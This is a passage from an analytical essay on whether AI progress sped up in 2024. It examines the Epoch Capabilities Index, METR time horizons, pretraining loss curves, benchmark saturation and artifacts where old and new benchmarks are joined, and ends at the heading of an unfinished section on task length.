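An acceleration requires only that one gain was larger than another over the same length of time, not a full interval scale. Lewis grants that people can often judge this roughly when the difference is big. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States, though nobody can say how many times further. But such judgments of AI don't clearly support the index. According to Ho and colleagues, many people found the step from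 GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while their index put the later step at 1.0 units and the earlier one at 0.6. They suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that the scores of early models are unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the gaps come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

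Defenders of the index can reply that a change of slope still needs explaining, whatever the units. Epoch AI concedes that a slope means nothing by itself and that the things we care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI, but maintains that a steeper slope on the same scale indicates faster progress. Something in 2024 made models reach high scores earlier than the old trend implied, and relabelling the scores doesn't change the dates on which models reached them. The stretch that removes the bend is also a more complicated account of the data than one shared curve, because every benchmark that separates models on both sides of 127 would need a curve that suddenly becomes almost twice as steep at that score.

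This reply works well against an arbitrary stretch in the scale, which would have to begin by coincidence just as reasoning models were arriving. It works less well against a change in the tests, because new tests arrived together with the new models. That would explain the timing, and the scale would no longer be quite the same.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and let difficulty follow any smooth rising curve instead. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis's worry about spacing is therefore justified over part of the scale. But the abilities they estimated for the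 leading models, after a change of units, matched METR's trend almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), so the overall trend held despite the errors in spacing. Because their analysis kept the logistic curve and the same tasks, it can't rule out an error in either.

### Thermometers, and what to do without one

Lewis sees some hope in the history of temperature. Early thermometers had floors and ceilings, as benchmarks do, because mercury freezes and alcohol boils. The two liquids also expand unevenly, so thermometers that matched at two fixed points gave different readings in between. At first, nobody knew which liquid to trust. Scientists used rough instruments to improve their theories, then used those theories to build better instruments, and repeated this until they had a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid.

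AI is easier to test than human intelligence in some ways, since models don't get tired and researchers can reset and retest them. But it is harder to measure than temperature. Thermometers roughly agreed with one another, and freezing and boiling water gave everyone the same fixed points. AI has few such points, and its measures follow different trends. The ECI rises roughly linearly, while time horizons grow exponentially.

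In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to build a difficulty scale that does not depend on how well people or current models do. Each question asks a model to continue a sequence, such as the minerals of the Mohs hardness scale paired with letters of the alphabet. A question's difficulty, in bits, is the length of the shortest hint found that lets a small reference model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model then takes. Each extra bit doubles the effort a systematic search for the answer could require, so a bit means the same thing throughout the scale. On 51 questions, twelve models succeeded less often as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their abilities in bits correlated at 0.76 with the ECI.

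The scale still depends on the choice of reference model, and many of the same questions came out harder when a smaller model was the reference. It also measures skill at continuing sequences, so the link to general capability still has to be shown. Twelve models are too few to show whether progress sped up in 2024, but a longer series of scores could help check the ECI, because the difficulty of the questions would not shift with each new generation of models.

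Until something like this works, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk. Incidents, insurance premiums and newly discovered software flaws are all evidence on that question. For AI as a whole, he thinks economic outcomes are the least bad summary. A doubling of unemployment clearly matters, while it's unclear why anyone should care if the ECI reaches 300. Money also has equal units, so the second billion dollars is as large as the first.

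Economic figures lag behind the technology, and they can conflict. AI companies' revenue, for example, has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment have been hard to see. These figures also don't directly measure the pace of research. If models improve steadily until they are just reliable enough to do a job unsupervised, revenue from that job may shoot up without any change in that pace. If companies are slow to adopt a much better model, revenue may barely move. A sharp rise in revenue would show that AI had begun to matter more, but not whether the bend in 2024 was real.

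## The case that the speed-up is real but narrow or temporary

It is possible to accept that the index and the time horizon measure real gains, yet doubt that AI in general now improves twice as fast. Perhaps only programming, mathematics and similar work sped up, and these happen to be the skills that researchers measure best. Or perhaps the speed-up came from a boost that developers can't repeat. Either claim can be true without the other, and both lead to different predictions from the two views already described:

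| View | Programming and mathematics | Work that needs judgment | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up is broad and lasting | Faster on any sound test | Faster too | The pace stays high or rises |
| The measures distort the pace | Faster only because the tests or the scale changed | No reason to expect a change | Depends on the tests |
| The speed-up is narrow | Faster on any sound test | The old pace | Could go either way |
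| The speed-up is temporary | Faster for a while | Could go either way | The old pace, from a higher level |

Even a temporary speed-up would leave models permanently ahead of the old trend. If the pace rose from 8 index points a year to 15 for two years and then fell back to 8, models would stay 14 points above that trend, which is nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

### Work that a computer can check

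Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. A computer can test code by running it and can check a mathematics solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one, so developers can score millions of attempts automatically. Scoring is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

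People who build benchmarks, like people who train models, prefer tasks that can be marked quickly and without dispute. The skills that are easiest to train are therefore also the easiest to measure, and an index will tend to contain too many of them. If progress in checkable skills rises from 8 points a year to 18 while progress in everything else stays at 8, an index with 70% checkable tasks will show a new pace of 15, almost double the old one. An index with 30% will show 11. Both are correct averages of the tasks they cover, but it would be a mistake to read the 15 as the pace of AI as a whole.

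Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, which fits this view only loosely because a computer marks WeirdML too. The result suggests that progress sped up where developers aimed their training, rather than on everything a computer can check.

### Judgment tasks

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's task suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that need judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

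Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff had no use for any of the designs, so the bar must be fairly low.

Judging research plans seems to be hard for models as well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced researchers score AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. Another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have had little of the relevant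 judgment.

These results show that models are worse at judgment than at code, but the narrow view requires evidence that judgment is improving more slowly or failed to speed up. A model can be bad at a skill while improving at it quickly. Going from clearly below a bar to borderline above it within a year might be fast or slow progress, and there is no earlier year to compare it with. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. For now, the narrow view rests on a good explanation of why checkable skills should improve faster and a gap in level that fits this explanation, but nobody has measured the difference in pace.

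### Before and after reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss offers a different way to see where the gains came from, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A model in pretraining learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token),

the average over N tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51. Lower is better. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

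OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this number tracks the heart of AI progress. In his view, the other methods developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. A Chinese technology outlet's report on Kaplan's charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

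| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The sizes of the two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

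Within each company, models with lower loss don't reliably score higher on the index. The three Sonnets, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost identical losses, yet they gained 10.5 index points, a rate of about 16 a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. These models were therefore hardly progressing when measured before reinforcement learning, but were progressing quickly when measured afterwards.

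OpenAI's loss figures support the narrow view of the 2024 speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from later stages of training. If those stages mostly rewarded checkable answers, we would expect the largest gains on checkable tasks. But the loss figures can't prove that the gains were limited to those tasks. Reinforcement learning might also teach models general habits, such as checking their own work, and these would not show up in the loss either.

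In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with progress in loss speeding up far more than progress on the index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Measured by loss, progress was therefore slow until 2026 and then sped up sharply, while the index shows the first big change in 2024.

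#### What the loss curves show about pace

The recent fall in loss does not rule out a narrow speed-up. A model that predicts text better should improve at many things, but OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, and code is one of the domains to which the speed-up may be confined. A company could lower that loss by training on more or better code, without improving the model much elsewhere.

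The bend could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data, meaning text kept out of training. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact, but mentions a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer on average and therefore harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the switch, GPT-4o's loss looks too high and the years up to 2025 look too flat. This would exaggerate the bend, but it would not explain why loss fell so steeply in 2026, long after the switch.

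Anthropic's curve bends less clearly. The steepest part of what 机器之心 describes as a sharp downward turn in 2026 is in models that Anthropic has not released. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. It fell to 0.237 in the autumn with Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, a pace of about 0.03 a year at most. The internal models went from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, a pace of about 0.052 a year, but three months is a short time to measure a trend.

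Equal drops in loss, like equal gains on the index, may not represent equal amounts of progress. Loss must have a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how close that floor is. A drop of 0.01 near the floor may take far more progress than the same drop higher up. So these curves are good evidence that pretraining improved again in 2026, at least at OpenAI, but poor evidence for any particular multiple.

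### A boost that runs out

The argument that the speed-up is temporary is that developers can't keep increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning so quickly. Before 2024, they used very little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total triples. Its share will be about 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three, and in the fourth year it would have to exceed 100%. Well before then, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, and progress that depended on the faster growth will slow down.

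*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing budgets.

So far the slowdown has not appeared at Anthropic, where METR measured a further speed-up in the year to October 2026. This doesn't refute the argument about reinforcement learning, because better pretraining may have taken over just as the earlier boost was fading. But it does show that the argument is a weak basis for forecasting the overall pace, since progress can stay fast even if every source of it runs out, as long as developers keep finding new ones. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki thinks another "avalanche" of fundamental advances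 in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Anyone predicting a return to the old pace has to argue that new boosts are becoming rarer, not just that each one ends.

### Six months of progress in two

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is the best-known case of a jump that might not last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's results, gives the model's AECI score as about 161, estimated from Anthropic's chart, compared with about 153 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

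The title's eight months come from a different calculation. Anthropic fitted lines with a bend at various models. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which is 1.86 times the old pace. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, which is 4.28 times the old pace, so two months produce 8.6 months of progress. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. It is also sensitive to timing. If Anthropic had waited one more month, six months of progress would have taken three months, and the pace would have doubled instead of tripling.

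Soon after the announcement, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought the first two were the most plausible but couldn't rule out any.

The jump with Mythos Preview may be a fluke, or it may be Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry. One model should not change anyone's estimate of a trend by much, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the company's old trend. A jump that was large for Anthropic could also be ordinary for AI as a whole. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index before, and when outsiders converted its scores to that index, Mythos Preview landed roughly on the industry-wide trend.

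METR's later measurement makes a pure fluke unlikely, because it covers a full year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate of 1.9 is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic got by placing the bend at Opus 4.5. The threefold or fourfold pace looks like an accident of where the bend was placed, but the near doubling has held up. Catching up may account for part of the early rise, but it is a weaker explanation now that Anthropic's later models are at or near the top of the index.

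**An unusually large training run.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. A company can't make such a leap in size every two months. It gets the capabilities early, then has to wait for its computing power to catch up. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend also fits this explanation, if Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of models.

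Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that Anthropic had used around 10^27 operations to train Mythos Preview. The essay notes that this is about what the long-run trend in training compute predicted, so even a run of that size might not have been unusual for the industry. Anthropic has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Mythos Preview could be an exception, but if later record-setting models needed less than a tenth of Greenblatt's figure, a single burst of spending can't explain why progress continued. Fable 5 had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview in June and scored 169.9 on the AECI, apparently about nine points higher, so much of the later gain seems to have come after pretraining.

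**General agentic skill.** A model that plans and corrects its own mistakes well enough to finish work lasting several weeks may need to learn little more to handle work lasting several months. If so, the speed-up should continue, at least on tasks that models do on their own. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a project of a million lines of code.

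METR's judgment tasks are more direct evidence about whether models have a general skill at long projects than any later score on a coding test. Such a skill should help models design a useful evaluation, but they were still not good enough at this by November 2026. OpenAI similarly found that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. It remains quite possible that models have a more limited skill at long projects with clear goals.

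**AI-assisted research.** Todd doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace. His reasoning depends on how uplift, the extra work people get done with AI, turns into progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a doubling of researchers' output does not double the pace. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold uplift would speed up progress about 1.2-fold, and Greenblatt that a fourfold uplift would speed it up about 1.75-fold. Both estimates roughly fit the formula

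pace = uplift^0.4.

Under this formula, tripling the pace takes a sixteenfold uplift. Anthropic's researchers had given a median estimate of a twofold uplift from Opus 4.6, which would make the pace about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic expected uplift to have a smaller effect than the formula gives, and thought that even doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold uplift. It also interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed those advances to human research, but did not disclose the details.

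METR's November report revived AI-assisted research as an explanation for progress in the months after the Mythos jump. The AI Futures Project infers from METR's estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same formula, that would require an uplift of just under fourfold, which is about what Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview in an informal survey. Todd suspected that such answers were far too high, and if Anthropic's own conversion is right, even a fourfold uplift would not be nearly enough. METR adds that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. AI-assisted research is therefore a poor explanation for the Mythos jump. It is a serious explanation for the later progress, but the question remains unsettled.

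A narrow speed-up need not be temporary if it is in the right area. Programming is a large part of AI research, so models that improve only at programming could still help build better models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher would also have to choose which experiments are worth running, and the evidence of progress is thinnest for this kind of judgment.

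## Does replacing saturated benchmarks steepen the trend?

Most benchmarks stay useful for only one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a trend that runs from 2022 to 2026 has to combine at least two generations of tests. Progress can look slower than it is when models score near the ceiling of an old benchmark, and faster than it is if researchers link the new benchmark's scores to the old ones badly.

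### How a ceiling hides progress

*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that test makers have to trade precision against range. If all the questions on a 1,000-question test are about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models at that level, but almost none between much stronger or much weaker models. If the questions vary from easy to very hard, the test covers a wider range of ability, but it has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

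The essay uses the ECI formula to estimate how much precision a test loses near its ceiling. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies an ECI of 176, give or take 4. The error is about five times as large because near the ceiling a small change in score corresponds to a large change in ECI. The real loss of precision is probably somewhat smaller, since scores also vary less near 100%.

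A ceiling can also make a score too low. If 5% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that answers every question correctly gets 95%. Unless someone corrects for the faulty questions, the formula will put that model at 176, no matter how much more capable it is.

The hidden progress may then appear all at once. In an invented example, the best models gain 8 points every year, but in the second year they reach the ceiling of the hardest test available. The measured gains might be 8 points, then 3, then 13 when a harder test arrives, then 8 again. The average is right, but annual progress appears to more than quadruple between the second year and the third. Running the older models on the new test removes the error by showing that the second year's models were 5 points better than they had seemed. The index includes this correction only where somebody has tested the older models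 again.

### How many benchmarks have worn out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the maximum and their scores no longer reliably separate them. If the best models bunch together well below the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again.

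To put a number on this, they compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the random error to be expected in that gap:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / expected error.

If the top five models' scores differ by less than the noise, R is near 0 and the saturation index is near 1. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those 29.

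The exact share depends a good deal on how one estimates the noise. The researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, their method gives a saturation of 0.87, while using all 1,000 questions would give 0.01. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

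Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturation rate was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, though age still predicted saturation in a regression that included the other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the expected error used in the measure. Tests written by experts also seemed to resist saturation better than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

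Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with private questions did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out an advantage.

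Many young benchmarks are already saturated, which is consistent with a lifetime of one to three years. But the study covers only a single point in time, so it can't show whether benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to, which is what people usually claim when they cite saturation as evidence of acceleration.

### The chart of shrinking lifetimes

The best-known form of that claim is a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021). It shows that models once took decades to match human performance on a benchmark but by 2021 took only a few years. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 for the company Contextual AI. Models saturated GLUE, a collection of language tests, within a year of its introduction. Its successor, SuperGLUE, was meant to last longer but was saturated even faster. The update notes that scientists and publications had used the original chart as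 evidence that AI progress was accelerating.

A benchmark's lifetime on this chart depends on two quantities:

lifetime = distance from the first score to human level / pace of progress.

If models gain 10 units a year, they take six years to reach human level from 60 units below it, and two years from 20 units below. The chart doesn't show this difference in starting points, because it sets the best result in the paper that introduced each benchmark to −1 and human performance to 0. Every line therefore rises the same distance to reach human level, and a steeper line may mean either that models improved faster or that they started closer to human level.

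The starting distance probably did shrink. *Dynatask* (2022) says that researchers usually create a new benchmark once models do very well on the current one. The new test has to be hard enough to challenge today's models, but it doesn't have to be far beyond them. The 2023 update also shows that the choice of benchmark affects the slope. After models saturated SuperGLUE, researchers built much harder tests, and the lines became slightly less steep. The update attributes this partly to a change in testing, since models now often had to answer with few or no examples. The flatter lines were not a sign that AI had slowed down.

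Counting only the benchmarks that models have beaten creates another bias. By 2023, a benchmark from 2020 could be counted only if models had beaten it within three years, while one from 1998 could have lasted 25. Newer benchmarks would therefore seem to be beaten sooner even if nothing had changed. The chart partly avoids this by also drawing unfinished lines, such as the one for BIG-Bench Hard. Its data end before the trend bends in 2024, so it can't be evidence for that acceleration.

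### Questions that today's models fail

Some tests are slightly too hard for current models because their makers check each question against those models. On Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues' platform, people wrote questions over several rounds, checking them against the best available model. Makers of other tests have similar aims. For example, Ho and colleagues include SimpleBench, from October 2024, whose subtitle describes it as a test on which people without special training outperform current frontier models.

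Building a new benchmark from questions that current models fail is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can also make later progress look too fast. A model fails some questions because it lacks the ability and others through bad luck. If a test keeps only the failures, it keeps the bad luck too, which won't repeat, so later scores can rise without any gain in ability. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

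Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 easy questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of 500 hard ones. On one attempt, it should fail 50 of the easy questions and 450 of the hard ones. If those 500 failed questions become a new test, the model's score from that first attempt is 0%. If the same model tries them again, it should get 45 of the easy questions and 45 of the hard ones right, which raises its score to 18% even though the model hasn't changed.

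A different model of equal ability may gain even more. If the questions it finds easy are unrelated to the ones the first model finds easy, it should score 50%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but it would still look like progress if the second model came out later.

Selection of this kind makes the pace look too fast, but it produces a false acceleration only if it becomes stronger or more frequent. Suppose the real pace is 8 points a year and each replacement adds 2 false points to an index. The measured pace is 9 with one replacement every two years and 11 with three. Many more new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, so a false acceleration is plausible. However, the practice was not new, since the index already included Adversarial NLI, whose questions people wrote to fool 2019 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks were selected because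 earlier models had done badly on them. No one has measured how much this kind of selection adds to the index. Test makers could largely prevent the problem by retesting the models they used for selection or by leaving out those models' scores.

### What happens where the tests meet

The index avoids the chart's main weakness by accounting for each benchmark's difficulty. Whether it joins the benchmarks soundly depends on how well the fit estimates their difficulty and discrimination.

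Ho and colleagues think that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on these tests, so most of the scores lay on the flat bottom part of the curve. An error of this kind could inflate the scores of the newest models and would shrink as stronger models took the tests. A later edition of the index makes it possible to check:

| Model | ECI in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis | ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis |
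|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

After more than eight months of further results, no score had moved by more than about a point, and most had risen. Inflated difficulty at the edge of the data therefore does not explain why the trend steepened in 2024.

Lewis's suspicion is about discrimination. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 on discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. He estimated this with regularization, a penalty on extreme values that keeps the fit from following noise but also makes steep benchmarks look flatter than the scores alone would suggest. Without the penalty, he found a ratio of about 2.

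The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used also give some support to his claim that the newer tests lean towards reasoning. At least eight of the 22 newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming or computer security, compared with two of the 17 older ones. But the newer group also includes tests of video understanding, story writing and locating photographs, which don't obviously favor reasoning models. This balance affects the index because each benchmark counts separately, even when several test the same skill. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. A skill tested by many benchmarks therefore has more influence on the index's measure of "general" capability.

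Tasks with many steps should separate models more sharply. If a task takes ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. So an improvement that raises the score on a one-step test from 80% to 90% more than triples the score on the ten-step test. This larger jump is an error only if the fit doesn't account for how steep the newer test is.

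#### A worked illustration

As a hypothetical example, suppose that real progress is steady at one unit a year and that the new tests' real discrimination is twice that of the old ones, as in Lewis's fit without the penalty. Suppose also that the penalty makes the fit underestimate the new tests' discrimination, putting it at only 1.5 times that of the old ones.

In the index formula, a gain in capability multiplied by discrimination gives the gain in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. To recover the gain in capability, the fit divides by its own estimate of discrimination:

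measured gain = real gain × real discrimination / fitted discrimination.

| | Before the join | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain per year | 1 | 1 |
| Real discrimination | 1 | 2 |
| Gain in log-odds per year | 1 | 2 |
| Discrimination in the fit | 1 | 1.5 |
| Measured gain per year | 1 | 1.33 |

If new tests are twice as sharp as the old ones but the fit estimates a factor of only 1.5, steady progress appears to speed up by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. The measured speed-up on the ECI is about 1.9, so dividing out the artifact would leave a real speed-up of about 1.4. In index points, the pace after the bend would be 11.6 a year instead of 15.5, still well above the earlier 8.3. For the artifact to explain the whole speed-up, the new tests would have to be about 2.8 times as sharp as the old ones while the fit estimated a factor of only 1.5.

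The example's assumptions mostly make the artifact larger than it is likely to be. The example treats the estimate without the penalty as the truth, although fits without one tend to exaggerate slopes when data are thin, as they are on the newest benchmarks. It assumes that the penalty doesn't change the old tests' discrimination. It also has the record-setting models switch from old tests to new ones all at once, whereas in reality many models took some of each. But it leaves out the lean towards reasoning, which could add to the artifact even if the fit got every slope right.

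Epoch AI has since changed the part of the method that the example depends on. Its *Our latest work* dates the revision to November 4, 2026. The fit is now Bayesian and, according to Epoch AI's description of the method, estimates from the data how much the benchmarks' slopes vary. If the slopes differ more than the old penalty allowed, the new fit should capture more of the difference. Both trend analyses in the earlier table predate the change, so repeating them with the new version would be an easy way to test the illustration.

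### Does the explanation fit the other measures?

The mathematics index is a useful check because all its tests cover one subject. It also accelerated, and a drift from general knowledge towards mathematics can't have caused that. Its statistical model also penalizes differences in discrimination much less. Epoch AI set the penalty so that 95% of the questions' slopes would lie within a factor of ten of the median. A penalty that weak is unlikely to shrink a factor of 2 to 1.5.

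Lewis replies that the mathematics index also switches from an older test to newer ones. MATH Level 5 is its only main component from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the harder tests that followed. He thinks this index may bend less than the ECI because the artifact is weaker in it, though he admits that he may be seeing what he hopes to see. But a 30–40% gap means that the newer tests have 1.4 to 1.7 times the discrimination of MATH Level 5, which is about the same ratio as in the ECI. His explanation should therefore predict a bend of about the same size.

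The steady trend on WeirdML doesn't settle whether replacing saturated benchmarks steepens the trend. Lewis treats WeirdML as something like a negative control, a case where the suspected cause is absent and the effect should be too, because it has no point where one benchmark replaces another. But a negative control is only informative if it is otherwise similar, and WeirdML also puts unusual limits on how models work.

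A better test is to look at models without reasoning training. If the newer benchmarks stretch the upper part of the scale, they should do so for every model that scores there. If reasoning training alone caused the speed-up, other models should have kept improving at their old pace. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, which seems to favor reasoning training as the explanation.

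That average of 6 covers two very different periods, however. The record for non-reasoning models barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, then rose 11 points over the next year, to 137.6. Progress among non-reasoning models therefore sped up at about the same time as progress on the index as a whole, as it would have if the new tests had stretched the scale. Real improvement could also explain the pattern, since some of the other changes developers made in those months may have helped non-reasoning models too.

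The flat first year also depends heavily on one score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126.2, but the June 2023 version scored 121.9. The June version may really have been worse, or the difference may come from noise or the particular tests each version took. Their 90% intervals overlap. If the March model had the June score, Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models would rise by 8.3 points a year instead of 6.4, and reasoning models would be improving 1.7 times as fast as the others instead of 2.2 times. A four-point error in an early model's score can therefore change the apparent speed-up by about as much as the worked illustration does.

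### What a fixed set of tasks would show

Examination boards face the same difficulty when they compare students from different years. A common solution is to repeat some questions in every year's exam. If scores on the repeated questions rise, students have improved, however much the rest of the exam has changed.

The index has no such anchor tasks. Two models fix its scale, but they set only the size of the units. Both were released after the April 2024 bend, so they can't be used to check whether a point meant the same thing before it.

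Testing whether the joins between benchmarks caused the bend would require giving the same anchor tasks, ranging from very easy to well beyond current models, to every record-setting model since GPT-4 under the same conditions. If the log-odds of success on these tasks rose about 1.9 times as fast after the bend as before, the joins did not cause it, but if they rose at a constant rate, the joins did. A factor of 1.4 would match the worked illustration. Separate anchors for factual knowledge and for multi-step problems would also show how much of the bend came from the lean towards reasoning.

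Such a set would be hard to build. A range that wide leaves few tasks at each level, so measuring a change of slope precisely would take a great many tasks. Companies withdraw old models, and tasks that stay in use for years may leak into training data. METR's suite comes closest because models attempt a common set of tasks, but it too combines short tasks from one collection with longer ones from another.

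For now, benchmark ceilings are a poor explanation for the acceleration, because they make progress look too slow, and most of the progress they hide reappears once older models take newer tests. Joins between old and new benchmarks may have exaggerated the 2024 speed-up by a factor of perhaps 1 to 1.33, which would leave a real speed-up of about 1.4 to 1.9 on the index's own scale. That range is based on an illustration and assumes the measured speed-up is accurate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the measured figure begins at 1.3, so a faulty join and an unlucky sample together could still account for the entire speed-up.

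## Does measuring progress in task length exaggerate it?

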